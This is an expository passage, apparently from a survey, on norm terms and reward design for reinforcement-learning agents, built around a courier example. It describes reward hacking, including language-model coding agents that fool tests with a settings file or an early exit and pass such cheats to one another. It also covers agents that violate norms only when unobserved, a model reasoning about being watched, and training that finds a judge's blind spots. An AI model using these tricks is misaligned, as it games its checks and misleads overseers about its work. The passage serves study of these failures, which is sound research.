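An agent that earns points by punishing others may punish innocent agents or prefer that others break the rules. Köster and colleagues keep agents from gaining points through false accusations by having the game decide who is marked as a violator, and punishing an unmarked agent always loses 20 points. This works only if the marks are correct. If the game marked couriers on the street by mistake, their teammates would earn 15 points for each wrongful punishment.

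Vinitsky and colleagues set the penalty for an unwarranted hit at twice the reward for a justified one. An agent that can't tell whether a hit is justified can therefore expect to gain from hitting only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of agreeing with its classifier. The exact ratio may not matter much. When the penalty and reward were both 0.9, returns in the cleaning game were slightly lower but still above those of agents without classifiers.

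The classifier judges behaviour only by what the group has punished before. Agents also hit each other to win food, so if enough of them hit whoever stands near a berry, the classifier learns that standing there is an offence, and every later accusation counts as correct. Innocent agents may also waste effort on looking innocent. In the berry game, an agent that ate could turn grey, the colour of agents that did no planting. The agents learned to recolour berries rapidly to avoid this, so the researchers changed the colour rule.

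A punisher in the game of Köster and colleagues benefits from other agents' violations. It earns 15 points for each marked agent it hits, almost as much as from eating four berries, so it has no reason to stop a neighbour from eating the forbidden one. Violations fell anyway, probably because the agent that decides to eat the berry also bears the loss of 35 points. Two agents couldn't profit by taking turns as violator and punisher, because they would lose a combined 16 points on each staged violation (4 − 35 + 15 = −16).

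The danger is greater when the punisher could have prevented the violation. Suppose the crosser receives the full penalty and a courier earns 3 points for reporting it. A courier that sees a teammate walking towards the gate gets nothing for a warning. If it waits and reports the trespass, it gets 5 points from the team score and 3 for the report. Deducting 10 points from every courier for a trespass would make the warning more attractive, because waiting would then bring 5 − 10 + 3 = −2. But if the penalty applied only to reported trespasses, a courier would gain 3 points and lose 10 by reporting, so it wouldn't report the trespass. A team penalty therefore needs a detector that doesn't rely on the couriers' reports.

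### Inferring rules without rewarding punishment

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, avoid these incentives by not rewarding punishment. Their agents assume that the others follow a shared set of rules and try to infer it from what they do. Each agent receives

own reward − expected cost of breaking the rules it believes in

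The agents start with a set of possible rules and a probability for each. Some rules are prohibitions, such as not picking apples in somebody else's territory. Others are obligations with a deadline, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. After each action it observes, an agent raises the probability of rules that make the action more likely and lowers the probability of rules that make it less likely.

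For example, suppose a new courier thinks there is a 10% chance that the garden is forbidden. It expects others to take the street 95% of the time if the rule exists and 30% of the time if it doesn't. If breaking the rule has a cost of 12 points, the newcomer's calculation changes as follows:

| Street trips seen | Probability of the rule | Expected cost of trespassing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.2 |
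| 1 | 26% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 53% | 6.3 |
| 3 | 78% | 9.3 |

The shortcut gains 5 points, so the newcomer starts to comply after seeing two trips. Adding up the penalties over every possible set of rules would take too long, so the real agents either follow each rule whose probability passes a threshold or draw a set of rules at random according to their beliefs.

Unlike the demonstration method of Scheutz and Little, this method can distinguish some norms from habits. If couriers avoid the garden because their customers live elsewhere, their own interests explain the route, so it provides little evidence of a rule. Avoiding a shortcut that would earn points is much stronger evidence. The inference can still go wrong if the agent misjudges what others want, for instance because it doesn't know they fear the gardener's dog.

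Oldenburg and Tan report that their agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error. Norms also survived when newcomers replaced experienced agents, and groups that started with different beliefs could converge on shared rules. But Oldenburg and Tan's agents had advantages over the trial-and-error learners, including a model of how the game works, a full view of it and a language for expressing possible rules. The newcomer in *NormGym* has no list of possible rules. The designer still has to set a high enough penalty for breaking a rule.

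### Right of way between a pedestrian and a car

In all these experiments, artificial agents played with other artificial agents. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, began by recording 3,456 encounters between 96 people, in which one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car at a crossing. Each player started with 50 points and lost some by changing speed. The first to cross gained 50. In a collision, both lost all their points, and the pedestrian received −150 and the car −100.

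In successful encounters, it became clear early who would go first, and one player yielded while the other went ahead. Priority usually went to the player with the better position or speed. The researchers described these patterns to a language model and trained a small, fast network to copy its decisions. Pairs of one human and the network scored 43% more than pairs of humans. This result came from instructions and imitation, without a norm term in a reward.

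A separate experiment did use a norm term. It compared a reinforcement learner trained on task rewards alone with one trained on three further terms as well. One rewarded increases in the expected total score of both players. Another penalised encounters whose outcome stayed uncertain for too long. The third used an angle from 0° (entirely selfish) to 90° (entirely selfless) to measure how much each player seemed to favour the other, and penalised pairs whose angles didn't add up to 90°. The sum is below 90° when both players push ahead and above it when both hold back.

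The norm terms appeared to work well. By the end of training, the estimated probability of a collision was about 0.05 with them and 0.15 without. In a tournament among ten artificial policies, the agent with norm terms had the highest individual score and the highest combined score with its partners. The agent without them also scored fairly well, but its partners did much worse.

However, the norm terms may not account for the whole drop in collisions. The researchers tuned the two rewards separately, and the one with norm terms also put twice as much weight on the predicted risk of a collision (0.030 compared with 0.015). The norm also helps the players score, like the taboo on poisonous berries. The experiment therefore supports using a norm term to help agents coordinate, but it doesn't show how to make couriers give up the 5 points from the shortcut.

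### How cheating spreads

Agents can also learn violations from each other. The clearest evidence comes from language models that write code together, where the violation, like the garden shortcut, is to fool the automatic tests instead of solving the problem.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, first produced agents that cheat. They gave small language models background knowledge about the test software and then rewarded them for passing tests that could be fooled. Some learned to add a settings file that makes failed tests count as passed, and others learned to stop the program before it could record a failure. The researchers then showed other models, which they had not trained to cheat, up to ten of these agents' accepted submissions for different problems. A new submission counted as cheating only if it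 contained a known trick, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check. With ten examples, the cheating rates included:

| Model | After examples with the settings file | After examples with the early stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The settings file probably spread more easily because it looks like ordinary test equipment. A low rate isn't always a sign of good conduct, since some weaker models may have been unable to use the trick.

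On hard problems, cheating could persist after the agent that started it had left and the remaining agents saw only each other's work. As a rough model, suppose each agent sees k accepted submissions, copies a trick with probability θ when one of them contains it, and solves the problem honestly with probability u. While cheating is rare, its share of submissions grows if kθ is greater than u. With five examples and an honest success rate of 50%, agents have to copy the trick more than 10% of the time for it to spread. If the honest success rate is only 10%, that threshold falls to 2%.

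Hu and colleagues found that when cheating was rewarded, agents that assigned tasks could come to favour agents that cheated, without cheating themselves. Similarly, a dispatcher that gave the most parcels to the fastest courier would favour one that was fastest because it trespassed. In the study, having an agent review the code reduced cheating, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

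In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test what makes agents copy a cheat. The agents' instructions forbade cheating, but each problem contained a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The agents' weights never changed, so training during the experiment can't explain the difference.

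Telling single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised the number of cheats from 4 to 30 out of 68, even when the record was empty. But even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them in the record cheated. Agents can therefore learn a violation from a public sanction, as well as learning that it is disapproved of.

In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Susceptibility depended on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Within one conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem, but this tendency largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

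Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially before anyone had approved it. With one cheating agent in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the record labelled the cheating as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when it had no label. For couriers that learn from each other in this way, a warning would probably help most before the first trespass has earned the team any points.

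## How agents exploit the wording of the norm term

A penalty that is applied to the right courier at the right time can still teach it the wrong behavior, because the agent learns from the rule as written, which may omit part of what the designer meant.

### When a higher score means worse behaviour

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. It compares the reward that the designer wrote with the one that the designer intended. The two are "hackable" if there are policies A and B such that

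written return of A < written return of B
intended return of A > intended return of B

Suppose policy B earns a higher return than policy A under the written reward but a lower return under the intended one. An agent that moves from A to B during training improves its written score and behaves worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable, which means that raising the written return can never lower the intended one.

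Suppose the designer thinks a trespass does 8 points' worth of harm but sets the penalty at 6:

| Policy | Written return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the street | 15 | 15 |
| Always cross the garden | 14 | 12 |
| Take the street on 85% of trips, otherwise stand still | 12.75 | 12.75 |

Taking the street scores highest on both the written reward and the intended one, so an agent that finds the best policy will behave perfectly. The rewards are still hackable, because trespassing scores higher than occasionally idling on the written reward but lower on the intended one.

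Skalse and colleagues proved that hackable pairs of rewards are almost unavoidable. If the agent can choose among all policies, including those that pick actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state times the expected discounted number of times the agent does so. Return is therefore linear in these counts. If each policy is treated as a point with the counts as its coordinates, each reward has one direction in which the return rises fastest. When the written and intended rewards have different directions, some small step raises the written return and lowers the intended one. If the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, there is a policy at the end of that step.

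The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that rewards depend only on the current state and action. A norm about who reached the gate first meets the condition on rewards only if the state includes the order of arrival. The theorem also requires the set of policies to contain a region in which all the action probabilities can vary a little. It still applies if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain such regions.

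With a finite list of policies, by contrast, an omission from the reward can be harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. The written reward gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, this omission does no harm, because the kitchen is never worth more than a rewarded room. But if the reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer those two rooms clean.

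Even an otherwise harmless omission from the written reward can become hackable when the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so at random half the time, gets an average of 0.5 on both the written and the intended reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the written reward and 1 on the intended one. The first robot therefore scores higher on the written reward, even though the second does more of what was intended.

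Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of policies, there is a useful unhackable reward that doesn't just copy the intended ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' counts must not all lie on one line.

The definition of hackability is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. An agent may never come across the policies that make a reward hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we can't tell from a reward's hackability whether the agent's final policy is good or bad.

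*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict test. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the written reward must correlate with the intended one. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the written reward does worse than the base policy on the intended reward. By this test, a courier that settles on the street isn't hacking, even though its penalty is too low. However, the result depends on the base policy. A courier that trespasses on half its trips would pass if the base policy trespasses on every trip.

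### Collecting the courtesy bonus

Suppose the designer rewards a courier with 2 points each time it gives way at the depot gate, which takes four steps. In 100 steps, the courier can make three deliveries for 45 points, or give way 25 times to a teammate that keeps walking back and forth and get 50.

A smaller bonus doesn't solve this. Deliveries earn 0.45 points per step, so four steps are worth 1.8 points. A bonus below 1.8 gives couriers no reason to stage encounters, but it is also too small to make a busy courier give way when it should. Any bonus large enough to encourage genuine giving way also encourages the staged kind, unless giving way happens to save the team time, and then the couriers hardly need a bonus.

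A penalty of 2 points for pushing past a teammate works better than the bonus. Pushing saves time worth 1.8 points but loses 2, and a courier can't collect points from a penalty. The designer could instead keep the bonus but award it at most once per completed delivery, so that a courier can't earn it without making deliveries.

Badly designed bonuses also led Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent to ride in circles and an agent in a boat-racing game to circle a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite the boat example in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* and warn that every term added to a reward gives the agent something new to exploit.

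*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives an example in which no bonus of any size works. The paper starts from the restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues, which rewards an agent for satisfying a rule. The agent is a merchant that earns 50 points for extracting wood or ore and 100 for each unit it unloads at the market. The norm forbids extracting wood. The merchant satisfies this rule whenever it does anything else, so the bolt gives it a bonus of r points on almost every step.

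The bonus r has to make up for the lost wood. Extracting the wood earns 50 points at once and 100 at the market six steps later. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103.1, so r must exceed that.

But the merchant can also stay in a dangerous area and keep trying to escape from bandits, which never works. This lasts 15 steps, compared with 10 for the trip to the market, so it brings five extra bonuses before the episode ends with a loss of 50 points. The trip is the better choice only if r is below 60.0, and no value of r is both above 103.1 and below 60.0. In the experiments, agents that received such bonuses got stuck in cycles that prolonged the episode.

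Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the method and subtracted points for violations. In an episode of fixed length, and without discounting, this would make no difference. A bonus of r on each of T steps, withheld whenever the agent breaks the norm, adds up to

r × (T − violations) = rT − r × violations

This is an ordinary penalty plus the constant rT. The constant matters only if the agent can change T, in which case the agent gains by making the episode longer. Many designs use penalties alone for this reason, although penalties can give the agent an incentive to shorten the episode.

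### Doing nothing, or leaving early

An agent can avoid most penalties by not acting, as many of the agents in *NormGym* seem to have learned. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan give an example in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, using a later version of the merchant's game. The only way to the market led through a dangerous area, and the only norm was to avoid such areas, so the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. The agent had found the policy with the fewest violations, and had not simply been deterred by penalties early in training.

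They solved the problem by adding a more important norm that required the merchant to reach the market before sunset. Their algorithm computed the smallest sufficient penalties, 15.5 points for arriving late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The merchant then crossed the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and stayed out of the second, even though the route through it offered more resources. The more important norm has the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant already earns points at the market and needs little extra incentive to go there. A penalty for undelivered parcels could work the same way for couriers.

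An agent is even more likely to do nothing if it ranks compliance strictly above its task. Neufeld et al. (2026) warn that when some risk of a serious violation is unavoidable, such an agent may ignore its task and all the less important norms to reduce that risk slightly. For example, a courier that put compliance first would never leave the depot if a crowded street carried a 1% chance that someone would push it into the garden.

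Ending the episode is better than waiting if waiting loses points. Suppose the detector wrongly reports a trespass on 1% of steps and each report subtracts 12 points. A courier that hasn't learned to deliver loses an average of 12 points in 100 steps even if it never moves, but loses nothing if it can leave at the start. A skilled courier would stay, because its three deliveries earn 45 points, which leaves an average of 33 after the false reports.

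This result is calculated, not experimental, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents behaved similarly. Early in training, they entered the lava more often when their shaping reward favoured ending the episode. A designer can remove the incentive to leave early by deducting at least as many points for it as a courier would expect to lose by staying.

### Dirt under the rug

A designer who knows how an agent might exploit the reward can penalise that behaviour directly. Osei tested this with the cleaning robot, which works on a 5-by-5 grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, up to 24. The robot's real task is to carry the dirt to the bin, one piece at a time, but it can also cover dirt with a rug. The sensor's count rises by 1 whenever the robot covers or picks up a piece of dirt, even if the dirt never reaches the bin.

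Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt always reached a sensor score of 24 but never delivered anything. The other, which delivered dirt as intended, averaged a sensor score of 23.9 and delivered 3.6 pieces. Their sensor scores are nearly the same, but covering dirt takes much less work.

A deep Q-network trained on the sensor score learned to cover dirt. Osei then trained another with a penalty of 2 points for each piece it covered, and 2 more if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Covering a piece now gained 1 point and lost 2. In a 40-step test after training, the two robots did as follows:

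| | Sensor reward only | With penalty and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |
| Pieces delivered | 0 | 2 |

Besides receiving the penalty, the second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the robot's memory, and its deliveries fell back towards the level of the robot without penalties. The robot therefore needed the demonstrations, probably because a robot that acts at random soon discovers the rug but rarely completes a delivery.

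Osei also proved that in every episode

gain in sensor score = pieces delivered + pieces covered + pieces still carried at the end

Each piece the robot deals with raises the sensor score by 1 and falls into exactly one of the three groups on the right. Subtracting 1 point from the sensor's reward for each piece covered or carried would therefore give the intended reward, although the program never observes that reward.

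The published figures partly contradict the text. Osei says the penalty eliminated both ways of exploiting the sensor, but the second robot's accounts show that it delivered two pieces and was still holding one at the end. The first robot's accounts show a gain of 2, which would bring the sensor from 20 to 22, not 23. Neither discrepancy changes the main result, but that result comes from a single layout.

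The formula works because Osei knew every way of raising the sensor score without cleaning. If the robot could also raise the score by sweeping dirt off the edge of the grid, neither penalty would apply and the formula would no longer hold. Designers of norm terms can rarely list every exploit in advance.

### Bringing about an exception

Agents can also exploit a rule's exceptions without breaking the rule. Suppose Vegan Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, except for an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts still earns points, so Pac-Man has an incentive to move next to orange ghosts and eat them, and a program that counts violations would not detect this.

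Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, call it norm avoidance when an agent follows the formal rules of a norm but uses loopholes to get around its purpose. Alcaraz discusses it at length in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, with an example from the Covid-19 lockdowns. Dog adoptions increased, partly because people with dogs could go outside for walks. People who adopted a dog for that reason followed the letter of the restrictions but defeated their purpose. Those who wanted a dog anyway did nothing wrong by walking it.

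Alcaraz distinguishes norm avoidance from reward hacking because the agent completes its task, though not in the way the designer expected. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, however, norm avoidance can also be reward hacking, because the intended and written rewards can rank some policies differently. This happens, for example, if the intended reward penalises Pac-Man for eating a ghost it sought out and the written reward doesn't.

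The more control an agent has over a norm's exception, the more easily it can avoid the norm. In one version of the merchant's game, the merchant may extract wood only if it has none. The program subtracts 100 points for extracting wood and adds them back when the exception applies. A merchant that could drop its wood without losing points would qualify for the exception at every tree. But unloading anywhere except the market loses points in this game, and the merchant extracted wood only once.

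### Who is responsible for the exception

To define norm avoidance, Alcaraz distinguishes non-compliance from violation. Non-compliance means doing what the norm forbids, and it is a violation only if no exception applies. If a norm forbids crossing the garden except in an emergency, a courier that carries medicine through it in an emergency is non-compliant but does not violate the norm.

Using an exception counts as norm avoidance unless it meets these conditions:

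- Something other than the agent brought about the exception, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The exception arose on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant path would have avoided triggering it.

As written, the definition requires both conditions. That can't be the intention, because Alcaraz approves of agents in the test cases that meet only one. The definition makes sense if either condition is enough.

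The agent also needs a way to tell whether it brought about the exception. Alcaraz has it learn a further Q-function, Q_D, which estimates whether the exception will apply at some point. The value is 0 if it never will and −1 if it certainly will. An agent that takes action a in state s is responsible for the exception if it had an alternative x with

Q_D(s, x) > Q_D(s, a)

An agent is responsible for an exception if it could have done something to make the exception less likely. For example, a courier is responsible if it picks up medicine that it could have left on the shelf. It is not responsible if the dispatcher puts medicine in every courier's bag, because nothing the courier does would make a difference. The program stores this result for the rest of the episode.

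Ordinary Q-learning would give misleading values here because it adds up rewards. An exception often stays in force once it applies, so the agent would collect more −1 signals on a long route than on a short one and seem responsible just for walking further. Alcaraz's update keeps the lowest value along the path instead of the sum.

### Three orderings and six cases

Alcaraz proposes three ways to use this information, each of which ranks the agent's criteria in strict order:

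| Name | Criteria, from most to least important |
|---|---|
| Lex | Fewest violations; least non-compliance under exceptions the agent brought about; most reward |
| Lex-C | Fewest violations; least non-compliance under exceptions the agent brought about; most goals reached; least non-compliance of any kind; most reward |
| Lex-O | The same as Lex-C, except that an exception doesn't count against the agent if it arose on a compliant path to one of its goals |

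Lex is the easiest to apply because the designer doesn't have to mark which states count as goals.

The test cases involve three norms. Cars must stay off the pavement unless an obstacle blocks the road. A household may buy energy from the national grid only if it has used less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. Trams must obey the speed limit unless they are late. The cases differ in whether the agent causes the exception, whether it has a compliant way to reach its goal, and whether it has a second goal that triggers the exception.

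| Case | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The road is blocked and there is no other route | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The road is blocked but a longer route is open | Take the longer route | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A household could use too little energy on purpose, to qualify for buying more | Use the optimal amount and buy nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
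| A household uses less because it shares energy with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram could wait for extra passengers, become late and speed | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tram has a separate goal of serving a busy stop | Wait there, then shorten the next stop instead of speeding | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lex wrongly drives on the pavement when a longer route around the obstacle is open. The car did not cause the obstacle, so driving on the pavement doesn't count against it, and the pavement brings more reward. Lex-C takes the longer route because it ranks compliance of any kind above reward. It ranks goals higher still, so it uses the pavement when there is no other way.

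Lex-C fails when the household shares energy, because sharing triggers an exception that the household then refuses to use. Under Lex-O, the household can buy energy because it had an independent reason to share. Alcaraz considers this the right outcome but recommends Lex-C to anyone who disagrees.

These tests are tiny deterministic worlds, each with one norm and a handful of states. Alcaraz designed the cases around the same distinctions as the orderings, so a perfect score mainly confirms that Lex-O's formula works as intended. When an ordering left several behaviours tied, Alcaraz counted the worst one, which makes the test somewhat harder.

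The comparison with a reward-only agent is less useful, because that agent broke the norm in three of its five failures. An agent that minimised violations and then maximised reward would be a better baseline, because it would show how many cases need a test of responsibility.

### When using an exception is legitimate

Alcaraz holds artificial agents to a higher standard than people. A person has the right to adopt a dog for any reason, and a law against insincere adoptions would probably also stop some genuine dog lovers. Alcaraz argues that an artificial agent has no such rights, so it should behave ideally and not just permissibly.

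This standard is too strict for exceptions meant to encourage a behavior. Some cities open a fast lane to cars with several passengers because they want people to share cars. A driver who gives lifts to qualify for the lane is doing what the city wants. An agent trained with Lex would stay out of the lane even with a full car, because its own actions had triggered the exception. Lex-O would let it use the lane only if the designer had listed giving lifts, or something that required it, as a goal. Whether an agent is avoiding a norm depends on why the exception exists, and Q_D contains no information about that.

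Lex-C and Lex-O can also be too strict when the agent did nothing to trigger the exception. Suppose a flood closes the street and couriers may cross the garden until the water recedes. If a compliant route of 400 steps still reaches the customer within the shift, the agent takes it under either ordering instead of walking ten steps across the lawn, because both rank compliance above time. A designer who wrote the exception to keep deliveries moving would not want this detour.

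### Gaming the responsibility rule

Lex-O's leniency towards agents with a second goal creates a new loophole. Suppose only couriers carrying medicine may cross the garden, and one customer's house can be reached only that way. A courier has to reach the house and also fetch a letter, which it can get at the post office or at the pharmacy, where the pharmacist gives every visitor medicine to deliver. If it fetches the letter from the pharmacy, it can reach the house without the violation it would commit if it went to the post office instead.

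Choosing the pharmacy in order to cross the garden is norm avoidance under the definition, because the post office offered a compliant path that did not trigger the exception. But Lex-O's formula requires only that the courier's path be as likely as any other to reach the letter and involve no violations or avoidable non-compliance. It does not test whether another path would leave the exception untriggered. The courier would choose the pharmacy because that lets it reach two goals instead of one. None of the six cases covers this situation, because in every case with a second goal, that goal triggers the exception.

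Agents can also exploit exceptions that depend on time. In Alcaraz's earlier experiments, a taxi waited until evening, when it was allowed to speed. Evening comes whatever the taxi does, so the taxi isn't responsible for the exception if the episode would last that long anyway. Lex would let it wait and speed. Lex-C and Lex-O would probably prevent this, because the taxi could reach its destination within the speed limit.

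When outcomes depend on chance, an agent can also be responsible under the test for an action that makes an outcome only slightly more likely. If a courier has an 11% chance of meeting the pharmacist on one street and a 10% chance on another, taking the first street makes it responsible for any medicine it receives. Small errors in the learned values could have the same effect. For uncertain worlds, Alcaraz suggests accepting actions that fall slightly short of the best one, but an agent might then move towards an exception in small steps, each within the tolerance.

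Agents can also bring about exceptions for one another, a problem that Alcaraz leaves open. For example, one courier slips medicine into a teammate's bag, and the teammate crosses the garden. The courier that caused the exception never crossed, and the teammate that crossed did nothing to make the exception more likely. With a shared score, both gain 5 points each time, so they have an incentive to learn this strategy. The designer could hold the whole team responsible for any exception that a member brings about, but couriers would then lose points for exceptions they had no part in.

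## How agents exploit the measurement of compliance

Even a norm with no loopholes needs a way to detect violations. The norm term subtracts points for recorded violations, so an agent can reduce the penalty either by complying or by violating the norm in ways that aren't recorded.

### The courier that crosses at night

Suppose a camera at the garden gate records every crossing by day and none at night. One courier always takes the street, while another takes the street by day and the garden at night. If all training shifts take place by day, both earn 15 points per delivery and neither is penalized. No value of λ separates them, because λ multiplies a violation count of zero in both cases. Training could produce either courier, depending on things the reward doesn't influence, such as how the agent's network extends what it learned by day to situations outside its training.

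Adding night shifts to the training makes the problem worse, because the second courier then earns 20 points for each night delivery and the first earns 15. Training therefore favours the second courier.

If half the shifts are at night, the camera misses half of all trespasses. A penalty above 10 would be enough if the camera missed them at random, but no penalty will deter the courier at night, because it can tell which trespasses the camera will miss. Removing the time of day from the courier's input would make a penalty above 10 sufficient again, since the courier would have to treat day and night alike. In a more detailed game, however, other inputs, such as street lamps or the number of customers, may reveal the time.

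The courier doesn't need any notion of being watched, because a Q-learner just ends up with a low value for the garden by day and a high one at night. Language models sometimes write out their reasoning about being watched. OpenAI published a case in which a model had instructions not to use code for its calculations. The model considered using code anyway, reasoned that anyone inspecting the conversation would see it, and decided to comply. A detector would correctly record no violation, but the record wouldn't show what the model would have done unobserved.

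### How training finds a judge's mistakes

A trained judge has blind spots that nobody knows about, so they are harder to describe than the camera's, but an agent can still find them by trial and error during training.

Suppose a judge misses 10% of violations, about the average for the judges that Mujtaba and colleagues trained. The courier can cut through the garden in many ways, with different gates, paths and parcels. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of n forbidden options is 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

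| Forbidden options tried | Chance that the judge approves at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

Once the courier has found an approved shortcut worth 20 points, it uses that shortcut on every delivery. The judge would still catch 90% of trespasses by a courier that chose forbidden options at random, but it catches none of the trained courier's trespasses. Zero flags after training could therefore mean either that the courier always complies or that it always trespasses.

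Real errors are correlated, so the chance usually rises more slowly than in the table. If the judge goes wrong only when the courier carries flowers, trying 50 paths with other parcels finds no errors.

Using several judges gives only limited protection. Yang and colleagues describe a method that combines the votes of several reward models because any single one may be unreliable. With three independent judges and a majority vote, a violation passes only if at least two judges miss it, which happens 2.8% of the time. With 50 forbidden options, there is a 76% chance that at least one passes. Treating an action as a violation if even one judge flags it would lower this chance to about 5%. But if each judge also flags 11% of innocent actions, the three together would flag almost 30% of them.

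### When the written reward stops tracking the intended one

Designers choose a written reward because, in the behaviour they have seen, it seems to match what they want. *Correlated Proxies* explains how training can break that match and how far an agent can safely depart from that behaviour.

The couriers can serve as an example if each delivery counts as a single choice. Suppose a trespass does 10 points' worth of harm, the penalty is also 10, and the camera works except on a few unlit evenings. The base policy is how couriers behaved before training:

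| Delivery | Share under the base policy | Written reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 90% | 15 | 15 |
| Garden, seen | 9% | 10 | 10 |
| Garden, unseen | 1% | 20 | 10 |

Under the base policy, the written and intended rewards have a correlation of about 0.78 and average 14.6 and 14.5 points respectively. They differ only when the courier delivers through the garden unseen, which the base policy hardly ever does. Training moves the courier toward such deliveries. A courier that managed to make every delivery this way would average 20 written points and 10 intended ones.

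The researchers prove a lower limit on what happens to the intended reward:

intended gain ≥ (1/r) × [written gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. The correlation is r, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. It equals the ratio of new to old frequency for each state-action pair, averaged over the pairs the new policy visits in proportion to how often it visits them, minus 1. This requires that the new policy do nothing that the base policy never does.

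For the courier that always crosses unseen, χ² is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. Its written gain is 3.5 standard deviations, but the formula subtracts 6.2, so it does not guarantee any improvement. For a courier that always takes the street, χ² is 1/0.9 − 1 = 0.11. Its written gain is 0.26 standard deviations and the formula subtracts 0.21, which guarantees an intended gain of about 0.1 points. The real gain is 0.5 points.

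The result suggests training on the written reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. With the penalty that the theorem implies, the best courier in this example takes the street on 97% of deliveries and crosses unseen on the other 3%. Trespasses fall from 10% to 3%, and the average intended reward rises from 14.5 to about 14.85. But unseen trespasses triple, from 1% to 3%. The penalty limits how far a courier can exploit the camera, but the courier still has an incentive to do so.

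The experiments in *Correlated Proxies* cover five settings. In a traffic simulator, the written reward was average speed and the intended one was short commutes. The trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving fast and left everyone on the ramps waiting. In a small grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes but also earned reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared watered. In four of the settings, the intended rewards were as follows, with higher numbers better:

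| Setting | Base policy | Written reward alone | Charge for unusual actions | Charge for unusual states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Training on the written reward alone ended below the base policy every time. A penalty based only on the choice of action was less reliable, because small changes in action can add up. In the insulin simulator, doses only slightly lower than the base policy's led to very different blood sugar levels. Similarly, a courier that turns off the street at one gate changes only one action out of thirty but ends up on the lawn.

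These figures use the best-performing penalty size for each method. A designer who can't observe the intended reward wouldn't know which size that is, although penalties based on states and actions worked over a wider range of sizes. The method also assumes a decent base policy. If couriers had always crossed the garden at night, the method would treat night crossings as normal.

### Penalising what a model writes

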